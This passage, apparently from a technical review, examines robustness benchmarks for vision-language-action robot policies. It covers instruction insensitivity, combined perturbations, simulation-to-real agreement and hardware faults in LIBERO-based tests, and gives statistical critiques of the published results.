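To address that possibility, Fei and colleagues next kept the scene the same but changed the target object in both the instruction and the success rule. For example, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects on the table. Success fell almost to zero. In the rollouts they examined, the arm nearly always carried out the original task. When told to fetch the butter, it put the soup in the basket. Butter is the target of another LIBERO-Object task, so the word wasn't new to the model.

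Rewording can't separate a policy that understands the instruction from one that disregards it, because the correct behavior is the same before and after the change:

| Instruction | Policy that follows instructions | Policy that uses only the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, new wording | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Blank | Has to guess from the scene | Succeeds |
| Names another object in the scene | Fetches the new object | Fetches the old object and fails |

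A policy is *robust* to wording if it acts the same way when two instructions mean the same thing and differently when they don't. It is *insensitive* to wording if it acts the same way in both cases. A small drop in performance when instructions are reworded is consistent with either, so a tester who wants to claim robustness also needs a test in which the correct response changes. The same applies to other inputs. For example, a policy that does not use object colour will pass every test that repaints the can, but will fail when asked for the red one.

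Each scene in LIBERO-Object goes with a single task, so a policy can identify the task without learning the words in the instruction. Jiang and colleagues exploited a closely related shortcut in their probe by replacing the instruction with a task number.

LIBERO-Goal is different because its ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction tells them apart. On the published version of LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% with reworded instructions on LIBERO-Object but only 53.2% on LIBERO-Goal. Seven of the ten models did worst on LIBERO-Goal when instructions were reworded. Most likely, these models do use the instruction when nothing else identifies the task, and fail more often when the wording is unfamiliar. The paper's conclusion that almost all models ignore instructions is therefore too broad. Fei and colleagues also write that a blank instruction caused a significant loss only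 on LIBERO-Long. This is hard to reconcile with LIBERO-Goal, where a policy without an instruction cannot tell which of the ten tasks to do.

### The same pattern in a policy trained from scratch

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Colosseum V2*. Their benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for one or two arms and 19 perturbations, with 200 rollouts for each task and perturbation. They compared π0.5, which had already been trained extensively on web and robot data, with ACT, a much smaller network trained only on the benchmark's demonstrations. ACT received the instruction through a separate, frozen text encoder.

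When the instruction was reworded but kept its meaning, ACT's success rate fell by an average of 0.3 points on the one-arm tasks and 0.6 points on the two-arm tasks, while π0.5's fell by 19 and 24 points. On these figures alone, ACT looks far more robust to rewording.

The benchmark has three further language tests: an instruction from a different task, random English words, and no instruction. ACT's success barely changed on any of them. Morgan and colleagues suggest that it ignores the text input, and it is hard to see how else it could succeed about as often with random words. π0.5 lost 64% of its usual success on the two-arm tasks when the instruction was reworded, 72% with no instruction, 88% with another task's instruction and 91% with random words.

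Some of those losses are what a good policy should show, because a robot that obeys an instruction for a different task will score zero if the simulator is still checking for the original one. The 64% loss under rewording, however, is a real fault, because the meaning hadn't changed. π0.5 was clearly using the instruction, but neither it nor the other policy was robust to language.

Visual perturbations lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 points on average, and π0.5's by 8 to 10. In unaltered scenes, ACT succeeded on 29% of one-arm and 45% of two-arm tasks, compared with 21% and 13% for π0.5. π0.5 therefore had less room to fall, although Morgan and colleagues left out tasks on which a policy's unaltered success was under 10%. They also trained the two models with very different settings, including a batch size of 256 for ACT and 4 for π0.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect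 of π0.5's earlier training.

### LIBERO-PRO's harsher verdict

Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO in the same month as LIBERO-Plus and reached a bleaker conclusion. Their benchmark changes the look of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 rollouts per task. They report that all three exceed 90% on standard LIBERO, but that performance nearly collapsed when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. On LIBERO-Goal with changed positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% and π0.5 scored 38%.

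In a task to put salad dressing in a basket, Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of soup, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper closed where it usually stood. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements as before. In another scene, a robot could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it consistently failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

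Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorised movements. Like Fei and colleagues, they found that policies reach for where the target used to be, and that a policy may disregard the instruction on LIBERO-Object. The two groups disagree about how general the failure is. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 kept 70% success under layout changes, and OpenVLA-OFT kept 92% with new backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues say overfitting explains the apparent stability under changes to objects and wording.

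Much of the disagreement about the effect of position arises because the groups changed different things. LIBERO-Plus averages results for displaced targets with results for added objects, which do less harm, and it preserves relations such as "next to the cookie box". LIBERO-PRO changes both the absolute and the relative positions of objects. The size of the shift also matters. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues moved the object progressively further, and success collapsed beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5. They give no unit, but simulators of this kind normally use metres, and 0.2 metres is more than the "small offset" their text describes. These results are consistent with those of Ide and colleagues, who used much smaller shifts and found that π0.5's success rate fell little.

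The training data probably matter as well. *RoboLab* tested a version of π0.5 that had learned from varied real recordings and had never trained in the simulator. On two very simple tasks, it succeeded in 95% of rollouts when objects started up to 20 cm from their usual places and in 62.5% at up to 30 cm. The tasks were too simple for a direct comparison with LIBERO-PRO, but the results suggest that VLAs don't inherently depend on objects being in one position. Further training on a narrow set of demonstrations may cause that dependence, as Ide and colleagues saw when they trained π0.5 on a single task.

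LIBERO-PRO is inconsistent about language. It describes policies that carry on unchanged when the instruction is gibberish, but elsewhere describes severe sensitivity to minimal rewording. The same model can show both behaviours on different suites, as the gap between LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal in LIBERO-Plus suggests, but neither is typical of VLAs in general. The claim of pure memorisation also goes further than the evidence. A robot that picks up soup instead of salad dressing has failed to check which object it is taking, but it may still be using its cameras to guide the gripper, as the black-frame results in LIBERO-Plus suggest.

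### When the best policy changes

LIBERO-Plus shows that policies lose different shares of their success under the same perturbation, so the policy that scores best in unaltered scenes may not be the best when conditions change. π0-FAST ranked eighth of the ten models in unaltered scenes but first when the camera was moved. UniVLA ranked fifth in unaltered scenes, first when the arm started in a new pose, and close to last when the camera was moved.

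In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals as image quality got worse. They ran four policies on LIBERO-Spatial, with 20 starting states and three wordings for each of the ten tasks, or 600 rollouts per policy at each of five levels of image degradation. Level 0 leaves the image unchanged. Level 1 varies the brightness by up to 20%, adds a little noise and shifts the image sideways by up to 8 pixels. From level 2 onward, square patches also hide parts of the image, and all the changes become stronger. Each level above 0 therefore combines several changes, all to the image.

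| Success rate | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 56.7% | 0.7% |
| UniVLA | 96.2% | 95.7% | 69.7% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67.3% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 32.0% | 1.3% |

OpenVLA's successes rose from about 457 to 502 at level 1, the mildest corruption, but collapsed at level 3. Testing only at level 1 would have made OpenVLA look unusually robust. The improvement is larger than chance would normally produce in 600 independent rollouts, but these rollouts were not fully independent because each starting state appears three times. Lin and colleagues don't suggest a cause for the improvement.

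The policies kept the same order through level 2. At level 3, OpenVLA-OFT moved from last place to second. Some of this reversal may be an artefact, because OpenVLA-OFT's 67.3% in clean scenes is far below its published LIBERO-Spatial result. Lin and colleagues couldn't identify the reason, though they used different wordings and a different time limit. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT was already well ahead of OpenVLA before anything changed, so its lead over OpenVLA at level 3 may not be a reversal.

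The corruption also wasn't equally severe for every policy. The software added it to smaller images for OpenVLA and UniVLA, so a patch of the same size hid about 30% more of their view. Those two policies had one camera, while π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT had two. Of OpenVLA's 41 successes at level 3, 31 came from one task. Even so, LIBERO-Plus independently supports the reversal between UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. Their scores under unaltered conditions were within two points of each other, but under image noise UniVLA scored 25.3% and OpenVLA-OFT 76.7%.

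A change of rank doesn't necessarily mean that the nominal winner is the wrong choice, because that depends on how often the bad condition occurs. Suppose a robot meets level 3 images for a share q of its working time and clean images for the rest. On Lin and colleagues' figures, OpenVLA-OFT does better overall than UniVLA only if

0.673(1 − q) + 0.320q > 0.962(1 − q) + 0.110q,

which requires q to be above about 58%. Few robots work in conditions that bad for most of the day. The same calculation for LIBERO-Plus's camera axis comes out very differently. π0 leads π0-FAST by 8.7 points with the camera in its usual place and trails by 50.6 when the camera has moved, so π0-FAST is the better choice if that happens in more than about 15% of attempts.

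### Do the results carry over to real arms?

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, where images and physical contacts differ from real ones. A policy could fail in simulation for reasons that would never arise on a real robot, or succeed in simulation and fail on a real robot. Three comparisons with real robots provide evidence on this, but all are small.

The most detailed of these tests is in *Colosseum V2*. Morgan and colleagues rebuilt five of the one-arm tasks in a laboratory and trained one ACT policy on 60 real demonstrations of each. They tested it in seven conditions: unaltered, with a different object size, object colour, background, light or table colour, and with no instruction. They ran 20 trials of each task in each condition, 700 in total.

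Across the 35 combinations, the simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). The line of best fit was

simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1,

with both rates in percent. A real success rate of 20% would thus go with a simulated one of about 32%, so the simulator tended to flatter the policy. Morgan and colleagues also divided each rate by the unaltered rate, to compare the effect of each change rather than the level of success. On that measure, simulation and reality differed by an average of 12.3 points.

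A gap of 12.3 points is less bad than it looks. With 20 trials, a measured success rate differs from a true rate of 50% by about nine points on average through chance alone, and dividing by another noisy rate adds to the error. But the comparison leaves out the most important perturbations, moving the camera and randomising object positions. Changes of those kinds caused much of the performance loss in simulation. The comparison does include the missing instruction, but agreement there is weak evidence because ACT wasn't using the instruction anyway.

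A supplement to the conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* (2026) adds a test in which a real arm picked up cookies. The arm succeeded 66.7% of the time in the unaltered scene, 26.7% with a new background or a moved camera, 33.3% with a new layout or image noise, 40.0% from a new start pose and 46.7% with a reworded instruction. The results at each severity level are all multiples of 20%, which suggests five trials per level and 15 per kind of change. If so, the drop from 66.7% to 26.7% is from 10 successes to 4, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Over all six kinds of change, the arm succeeded in about 31 of 90 trials, so the changes probably reduced its success. The order of the six results is very weak evidence of which changes are most harmful. Background was tied for the most harmful here but was the least harmful in simulation.

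For the third comparison, Yang, Dagli and colleagues ranked policies by their results on *RoboLab*'s 120 simulated tasks and compared the ranking with that of RoboArena, an open benchmark that evaluates policies on real robots. RoboArena gives each policy an Elo score, a rating invented for chess players in which wins against strong opponents count for more. Four policies had results on both benchmarks: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and a policy built on the vision-language model PaliGemma. The two rankings were identical, which gives a rank correlation of 1.00, the highest possible.

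Four policies can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated benchmarks would rank them identically about 4% of the time. These four were also easy to tell apart, with simulated success rates of 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4%. The ordinary correlation between the success rates and the Elo scores, which accounts for the size of the gaps between policies, was 0.68. With only four points, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about a third of the time.

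Even a perfect ranking of many policies would not let a buyer estimate how often the robot will succeed. A policy that scores 28% in *RoboLab* could succeed on 10% or 60% of real tasks without changing the ranking. The ranking would not validate the perturbation tests either, because an Elo score is a single number per policy and does not show how the policy performs when the wrist camera slips. Two benchmarks can rank policies in the same order while both omit the condition that causes the most trouble in use.

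The agreement also covers only policies tested on both benchmarks. NVIDIA's *RoboLab* leaderboard listed 21 policies in early December 2026. AMP1, which uses a language model as an agent, led with a success rate of 86.0%, and π0.5 tied for eleventh at 28.0%. According to the leaderboard page, policies rank on the benchmark as they do in the real world, but the published comparison with RoboArena includes no policy that scored above 28%. Several adjacent policies on the leaderboard are also less than one percentage point apart.

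## Robot arms tested with several conditions changed at once

A robot arm in a workshop may face low sun, a bumped camera and a worn motor at the same time. Tests that change one condition at a time give a success rate for each condition, but not for all of them together. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) examines whether the separate results predict the combined one. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, runs the same LIBERO starting states under each of six changes separately and then under all six at once.

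### The paired design

The six changes affect most of a policy's inputs and outputs. The external camera moves, the lighting changes, and the gripper starts in a different place. Noise, blur or compression degrades the images. The motors respond late or inaccurately. A paraphrase replaces the original instruction.

Sawada and Kasahara randomly drew ten of the 50 stored starting states for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, giving 400 configurations. Each configuration has its own fixed version of each of the six changes, such as a particular camera shift and motor delay. A policy attempts each configuration seven times at each of three severity levels. Six of the attempts apply one change each, and the seventh applies all six at the same values. If the combined attempt fails, a tester can check whether the policy also failed with the camera shift alone.

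This takes 8,400 rollouts per policy, plus 2,000 in unaltered scenes, for a total of 62,400 across the six policies. Four of them (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and VLA-JEPA) succeed more than 93% of the time in unaltered scenes. SmolVLA, a compact VLA, scores 76% there, and its public version had an eighth of the training used for its published score. PredVLA, a network of 0.68 million parameters that Sawada and Kasahara built, scores just under 80%.

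### Putting different changes on one scale

A camera shift in degrees and a motor delay in milliseconds have no common unit. Sawada and Kasahara therefore chose a reference size σ for every parameter and divided each change Δp by it. The severity of a change along one axis is the combined length of these ratios:

r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …), where uᵢ = Δpᵢ/σᵢ.

Levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to r = 2, 4 and 8. The table shows what each level means if the whole change goes into a single parameter.

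| Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera swings sideways | 7.0° | 13.9° | 27.9° |
| Light gets brighter | ×1.4 | ×2 | ×4 |
| Gripper starts elsewhere | 5.1 cm | 10.3 cm | 20.6 cm |
| Blur | 0.5 pixels | 1 pixel | 2 pixels |
| Motors respond late | 32 ms | 65 ms | 130 ms |

The change is usually divided among several parameters. A level 3 camera shift divided evenly among the camera's five parameters would swing it sideways by 12.5°, raise or lower it by 17°, move it 23 cm nearer or farther, and shift the point it aims at by 7 cm in one direction and 5 cm in the other. Paraphrases have no numerical measure. Level 1 changes the vocabulary, level 2 also rewrites phrases, and level 3 also restructures the sentence.

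Changes of equal severity aren't necessarily equally difficult, because the reference sizes were set in different ways. For the gripper, Sawada and Kasahara used the spacing between LIBERO's own starting states. For the motors, they measured how far the gripper strays when it replays fixed commands, and set the levels to give errors of about 10, 20 and 40 mm. For the camera, lighting and image quality, they used ranges chosen in advance. The scale is good for comparing a small camera shift with a large one, but comparisons between axes still depend on the chosen ranges, as they did in LIBERO-Plus. This is true even of a gap as wide as UniVLA's at level 3 (3.8% with the camera moved, 88.8% with the lighting changed).

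### Three ways to combine the results

Sawada and Kasahara compare three success rates at each severity level:

- S_indep is the product of the six single-change success rates. It is the share of configurations that would survive every change separately if failures under different changes were statistically independent.
- S_conj is the share that actually did survive every change separately.
- S_sim is the success rate with all six changes applied together.

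They illustrate these with six made-up configurations. Three of the changes cause one failure each, on three different configurations, and the other three changes cause none. Two configurations succeed when everything changes at once. So

S_indep = (5/6)³ × 1³ = 0.579, S_conj = 3/6 = 0.500, and S_sim = 2/6 = 0.333.

If all three failures had occurred in the same configuration, each change would still have a success rate of 5/6 or 1, and S_indep would still be 0.579. But five of the six configurations would have succeeded under every change applied alone, so S_conj would be 0.833. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a published table of single-change averages.

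In the actual results, S_conj was higher than S_indep at all three levels for every policy except PredVLA, which Sawada and Kasahara left out of this comparison because it almost never succeeded with all six changes. For OpenVLA-OFT at level 1, the difference was 4.6 points. Failures under different changes therefore tend to occur in the same configurations. Some of this overlap is expected, because a policy that fails from a given starting state in an unaltered scene will probably also fail from it under each of the six changes. If a policy always failed on the same 3.3% of configurations and no change affected it, its S_conj would be 96.7% but its S_indep would be 81.8%.

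### Emergent failures and compensated successes

An *emergent failure* is a configuration that succeeds under each change alone but fails when the changes are combined. A *compensated success* is a configuration that fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six at once.

Both can happen for simple reasons. Suppose a gripper can miss the centre of a can by up to 3 cm and still pick it up. If a camera shift makes it aim 2 cm too far left and a motor fault pushes it another 2 cm left, it is off by 4 cm and fails, although either error alone would be harmless. If the camera shift instead makes it aim 4 cm too far left and the motor fault pushes it 2 cm right, it is off by only 2 cm and succeeds, although the camera shift alone would cause a failure. This is only one possible explanation, because Sawada and Kasahara don't identify the mechanism in their own rollouts.

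Emergent failures lower the combined success rate and compensated successes raise it, so the two can cancel out. For OpenVLA-OFT at level 2, 54 of the 400 configurations were emergent failures and 55 were compensated successes. The combined success rate was therefore only 0.25 percentage points higher than S_conj, although 109 configurations had changed outcome.

The table gives the counts, derived from the published percentages, for this case and four others. The net difference is S_sim minus S_conj, in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval.

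| Policy and level | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Outcomes changed | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, level 1 | 39 | 35 | 18.5% | −1.0 (includes zero) |
| UniVLA, level 1 | 66 | 50 | 29.0% | −4.0 (−10.0 to +2.3) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, level 2 | 54 | 55 | 27.3% | +0.3 (−6.0 to +6.5) |
| π0.5, level 2 | 81 | 53 | 33.5% | −7.0 (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA, level 2 | 91 | 47 | 34.5% | −11.0 (−19.5 to −2.8) |

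In ten of the 18 combinations of policy and level, the interval for the net difference between performance with all six changes and what the single-change results implied excluded zero. In the other eight, where the net difference could be zero, the largest share of changed outcomes was 29.0%, for UniVLA. The largest share overall was 34.5%, for VLA-JEPA. Combining the changes didn't always make performance worse than implied. SmolVLA at level 2 did 5.5 points better with all six changes than its single-change results implied.

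At most 1.25% of PredVLA's outcomes changed, because paraphrased instructions alone had already brought its success rate close to zero, so very few configurations were left to become emergent failures. With all six changes, it succeeded 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.2% of the time at the three levels.

The cancellation doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants the combined success rate, but it does matter when somebody uses single-change tests to decide which situations a robot can handle. At level 1, VLA-JEPA passed every single-change test in 352 configurations, so screening with those tests would have approved them all, but it failed in 39 of them when the changes were combined. Screening would have rejected the other 48 configurations, where it failed at least one single-change test, although it succeeded in 35 of them under the combination.

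Sawada and Kasahara emphasise that 75% of VLA-JEPA's failures under the combined changes at level 1 (39 of 52) were emergent, meaning that the same configuration had passed every single-change test. This high share is not very surprising, because 88% of the 400 configurations had passed all those tests, so failures scattered at random would have been emergent about 88% of the time. The single-change tests did help predict combined failures, which occurred in 27% of the configurations with an earlier failure and in 11% of the rest.

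### How much of this is chance?

Three of the policies (π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA) use random numbers when they generate movements, so the same configuration can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This randomness can produce compensated successes and emergent failures even when the changes don't interact. For example, a policy that is unaffected by the six changes but fails 3% of attempts at random has six chances to fail in the single-change tests and only one in the combined test. It would succeed in all six single-change tests in 0.97⁶, or 83.3%, of configurations, and in the combined test in 97%. About 16.2% of configurations would therefore count as compensated successes and 2.5% as emergent failures.

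To check the effect of randomness, Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 altered rollouts for each of these three policies with a new random seed. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75. They conclude that the rates are stable. But the imaginary policy above would also pass this check, because its rates would repeat from run to run. A better check would count how often the same configuration has the same outcome in both runs, but the published comparison covers only the overall rates.

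Some net differences also weakened in the repeat runs. At level 2, π0.5's shrank from −7.0 to −3.0 points, and SmolVLA's gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. VLA-JEPA's net differences at levels 2 and 3 persisted, as did π0.5's at level 3.

OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA provide the better evidence that combining changes alters outcomes, because random movement generation can't explain their 109 and 116 changed configurations. Unusually hard starting states don't explain the pattern either, because the rates barely changed in almost all conditions when Sawada and Kasahara kept only the starting states that a policy solved in unaltered scenes.

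The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Sawada and Kasahara calculated them by resampling the 40 tasks, which accounts for the choice of tasks but not for the choice of versions of each change. Each axis has only ten versions of its change per level, and these recur across the tasks in the same combinations.

### Pairs of changes in LIBERO-Plus

A year earlier, Fei and colleagues had tested changes two at a time, using only OpenVLA-OFT. They left out language and ran all 15 pairs of the other six LIBERO-Plus axes, with 2,000 rollouts per pair. Their measure, the *compositionality gap*, is the covariance between the presence of one change and the presence of the other among successful rollouts. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one change, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. The definition then simplifies to

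Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

The gap is zero when the effects of the changes multiply. For example, if one change preserves 90% of the usual successes and another preserves 80%, the two together should preserve 72%. A negative gap means the combination preserves fewer successes than multiplying predicts.

All 15 gaps were negative. The table shows four of the pairs, with predictions based on OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% in unaltered scenes.

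| Pair of changes | Success with each alone | Predicted if losses multiply | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 57.3%, 85.8% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background and noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Camera and start pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Layout and light | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

For the camera and background the gap is −0.016. The figure looks tiny, but it corresponds to about a quarter fewer successes than predicted.

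Fei and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether the gaps could be due to chance. Of the 15 gaps, 12 were significant at the 5% level, and the other three all involve lighting. Their test allows for more chance variation than 2,000 rollouts per condition would produce. If the rollouts are independent, those three gaps are also significant under a test based on that fixed number.

They conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable". This claim is too strong for results from one policy. The multiplied predictions were always too high, by 3 to 13 points, but they put the 15 pairs in nearly the right order. The single-change results could therefore give a rough warning about which pairs are worst.

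Averages don't normally show whether failures are emergent, but they do for two of these pairs. Background changes caused failure in 14.25% of rollouts and noise in 28.5%. Even if no situation failed under both changes separately, the robot would still handle each change on its own in 57.25% of situations. It succeeded in only 51.1% with both changes together, so at least 6% of situations must be emergent failures, as long as the paired tests drew their changes from the same ranges as the single ones. The same calculation gives at least 5% for the camera and background.

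In LIBERO-CTRL, Sawada and Kasahara found no net loss for the same policy at level 2. This doesn't contradict LIBERO-Plus, because they compare the combined result with the configurations that actually survived, not with a multiplied prediction. They also don't move the target object or vary the background, which is part of the two largest shortfalls in LIBERO-Plus.

Fei and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention maps, which show how strongly the network weights each part of the image. In their example, a new start pose increased the weight on the gripper and a moved camera reduced it, but with both changes the network missed the gripper. In another example, the network missed a drawer when the background changed and noise was added, but it also missed the drawer with noise alone. A few selected images like these can suggest a cause but are weak evidence for one.

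### The number of combinations

Six changes can be combined in 63 ways, counting each change alone. LIBERO-CTRL tests only seven of these combinations, since it applies each change alone and then all six together. So when an emergent failure occurs, it is unclear from the results whether two of the six changes would have been enough to cause it. Running all 63 combinations at three severity levels would take 75,600 rollouts per policy, nine times as many as the benchmark uses now. If each change could have its own severity level, there would be 4,095 combinations and about 1.6 million rollouts per policy.

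In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm, varying only object position, table height and camera viewpoint. They still needed 2,331 trials to cover three tasks. Choosing each trial based on earlier ones typically required 20 to 40% fewer trials than random testing.

Testers can run fewer trials by testing each change alone and then combining only the harmful ones. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) proposes a protocol like this for visual changes, looking for interactions only among factors that cause a significant loss alone. This approach can miss changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. In Fei and colleagues' pairwise tests, a new background did the least damage alone but was involved in the two largest interactions, so a tester who dropped it to save time would have missed both.

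## Hardware faults in robot arms and the limits of robustness training

The tests so far mostly change the scene, the image or the instruction, but a robot's own hardware changes too. Somebody knocks a camera bracket, the arm's calibration drifts, or a new computer runs the control software at a different speed. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves every LIBERO task unchanged and alters only the robot's setup, along eleven axes. One of the nine policies tested had already been trained on altered images, so the results also show how far that training carries over to other faults.

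### How a hardware fault makes an arm miss

Suppose the wrist camera's bracket has twisted sideways by 4°. A can 15 cm in front of the lens now appears about 1 cm from where it would with a straight bracket. A policy trained with a straight bracket will tend to steer the gripper about 1 cm to one side.

A calibration error can make the arm miss without changing the image at all. The robot's software has to convert "forward" in the policy's frame of reference into a direction for the arm, and it relies on a measured angle to do so. Suppose that angle is wrong by 10° and the can stands 20 cm straight ahead. After a 20 cm movement, the gripper is

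20 × sin 10° = 3.5 cm to the side, and 20 × (1 − cos 10°) = 0.3 cm short.

The simulated gripper opens to 7.9 cm, which leaves 0.7 cm of clearance on each side of a 6.5 cm can, so one finger would come down on the can. If the policy aims again from a new image, the next 3.5 cm movement also goes 10° wrong but leaves an error of only 0.6 cm. By this arithmetic, an arm that kept correcting its aim with new images would reach the can. But most policies make several movements per image, and the detour takes the gripper through positions that no demonstration covered.

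Slowing the control loop makes the arm overshoot because of how these policies learn to give commands. They normally send 20 commands a second, each for a movement of up to 5 cm. The arm completes only about 17% of that movement before the next command replaces it, so the policies learn to command much larger movements than they need. At five commands a second, the arm has time to complete about 64%. When Cui and colleagues replayed the same batch of eight commands at both speeds, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at the normal speed and 17.4 cm at the slow one.

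OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight commands before it takes in a new image, so at five commands a second it moves for 1.6 seconds on old information instead of 0.4. At that speed, it kept only 10% of its usual success rate. With a new image every 0.4 seconds, it kept 80%. Giving it four times as long to finish the task raised the figure from 10% to only 21%. Cui and colleagues had predicted that changes in control speed would do little harm.

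### Results by fault and by policy

Each axis has five severity levels. A condition is one axis at one level in one LIBERO suite, which gives 210 altered conditions. Each policy made 500 attempts per condition, and the nine policies made 881,500 attempts in total. The pooled results exclude LingBot-VA, which had a version only for LIBERO-Long. The other eight policies succeeded in 93.2% of attempts with the standard setup, 76.7% at level 3 and 50.9% at level 5. Only level 1, at 91.4%, stayed within 5% of the standard rate.

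The level 3 figure has a 95% confidence interval of 74.2% to 78.9%, which accounts for the tendency of attempts at the same task to succeed or fail together. If Cui and colleagues had treated all 168,000 attempts as independent, the interval would have been about twelve times narrower. Neither interval can be used to estimate how often a working robot would fail, because the researchers chose the severity levels without measuring how far real setups drift.

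The table gives success rates in percent. The third column pools the eight policies at level 3. The columns for single policies average all five levels.

| Fault | Size at level 3 | Eight policies, level 3 | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | X-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.2 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Outside camera moved | 20° around the scene, 1.2× distance | 44.8 | 74.2 | 77.4 | 29.5 | 59.0 | 78.7 |
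| Outside camera twisted | 10° | 59.6 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 32.9 | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Different lens | 8° wider or narrower | 77.7 | 92.9 | 86.2 | 65.8 | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| Wrist camera displaced | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0 | 67.4 | 88.4 | 82.3 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Movements rotated | 10° | 75.2 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 96.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Movements too strong or weak | 20% | 90.8 | 93.2 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Control speed | 50 commands a second | 78.6 | 84.6 | 41.9 | 55.7 | 66.1 | 65.3 |
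| Noise in reported hand position | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| Robot base shifted | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 85.9 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| Table raised or lowered | 4 cm | 84.6 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 55.5 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | 84.6 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 87.4 |

X-VLA scored best with the standard setup but came sixth of eight on average across the faults. It did very badly when the outside camera moved but hardly suffered when the arm's movements were rotated. Cui and colleagues attribute this tolerance to its outputs. The other policies output a relative movement, such as "2 cm left of here", while X-VLA outputs a position to go to. The arm's controller keeps reducing the remaining distance to that position, so it can correct a movement in slightly the wrong direction without a new image. X-VLA makes 30 movements per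 image, compared with OpenVLA-OFT's eight. The policies also differ in their training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the outputs.

X-VLA's advantage also depends on how the benchmark applies the fault. The simulator rotates the remaining displacement between the hand and its goal, so the error shrinks as the hand approaches. A fault that rotated the goal's coordinates by 10° around the arm's base would shift a goal 50 cm from the base by 8.7 cm, and correcting towards the shifted goal would not reduce that error.

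Some policies appear robust to noise in the reported hand position only because they don't use it. NORA and MolmoAct never receive the reported position, so the noise could not change their scores. X-VLA does use it, and lost 20 points at the highest noise level. In a separate test on LIBERO-Spatial, Cui and colleagues added the noise to both the arm's controller and OpenVLA-OFT's inputs, as a faulty joint sensor on a real arm would. This made the arm move incorrectly, and success fell to 47% with 2 cm of noise.

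The gripper result comes mostly from oversized pads rather than worn ones. When the researchers replayed human demonstrations, worn pads had almost no effect on success at any level of wear, while the largest oversized pads cut success to between 37% and 72% of the usual rate. In one task, the gripper still picked up a mug but dropped it on the way to the microwave.

### Two policies with the same nominal score

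*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader mix of 22 perturbations. Ten affect the images, four the instruction, three the reported state of the arm, three the commands and two the scene. Seven policies made 93,800 attempts in total. Two of them, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, scored 95.00% in unaltered scenes but averaged 57.38% and 49.67% under the perturbations.

More than a third of that difference comes from one perturbation, which adds one to three distracting clauses to the instruction. GR00T-N1.7 averaged 63.0% on it and AVA-VLA 1.3%. Without it, the difference would be 5.1 points. Someone whose robot only gets instructions from a fixed menu could reasonably ignore this perturbation. The equal nominal scores are also imprecise, because each comes from 200 attempts and has a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 98%.

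The overall drops in *LIBERO-MOR* are hard to interpret. Compressing images to JPEG quality 90, which people can barely notice, lowered π0.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5%, and very slight image noise lowered it to 74.0%. Losses this similar suggest that something else differed between the altered and unaltered runs. Chen and colleagues report a limit of 220 steps for every attempt, far below the usual 520 for LIBERO-Long. If the unaltered runs were allowed more steps, failures on the long tasks could account for a loss of about this size. But that would not explain why π0.5 succeeded 75.5% of the time with one extra object on the table and 93.0% with five.

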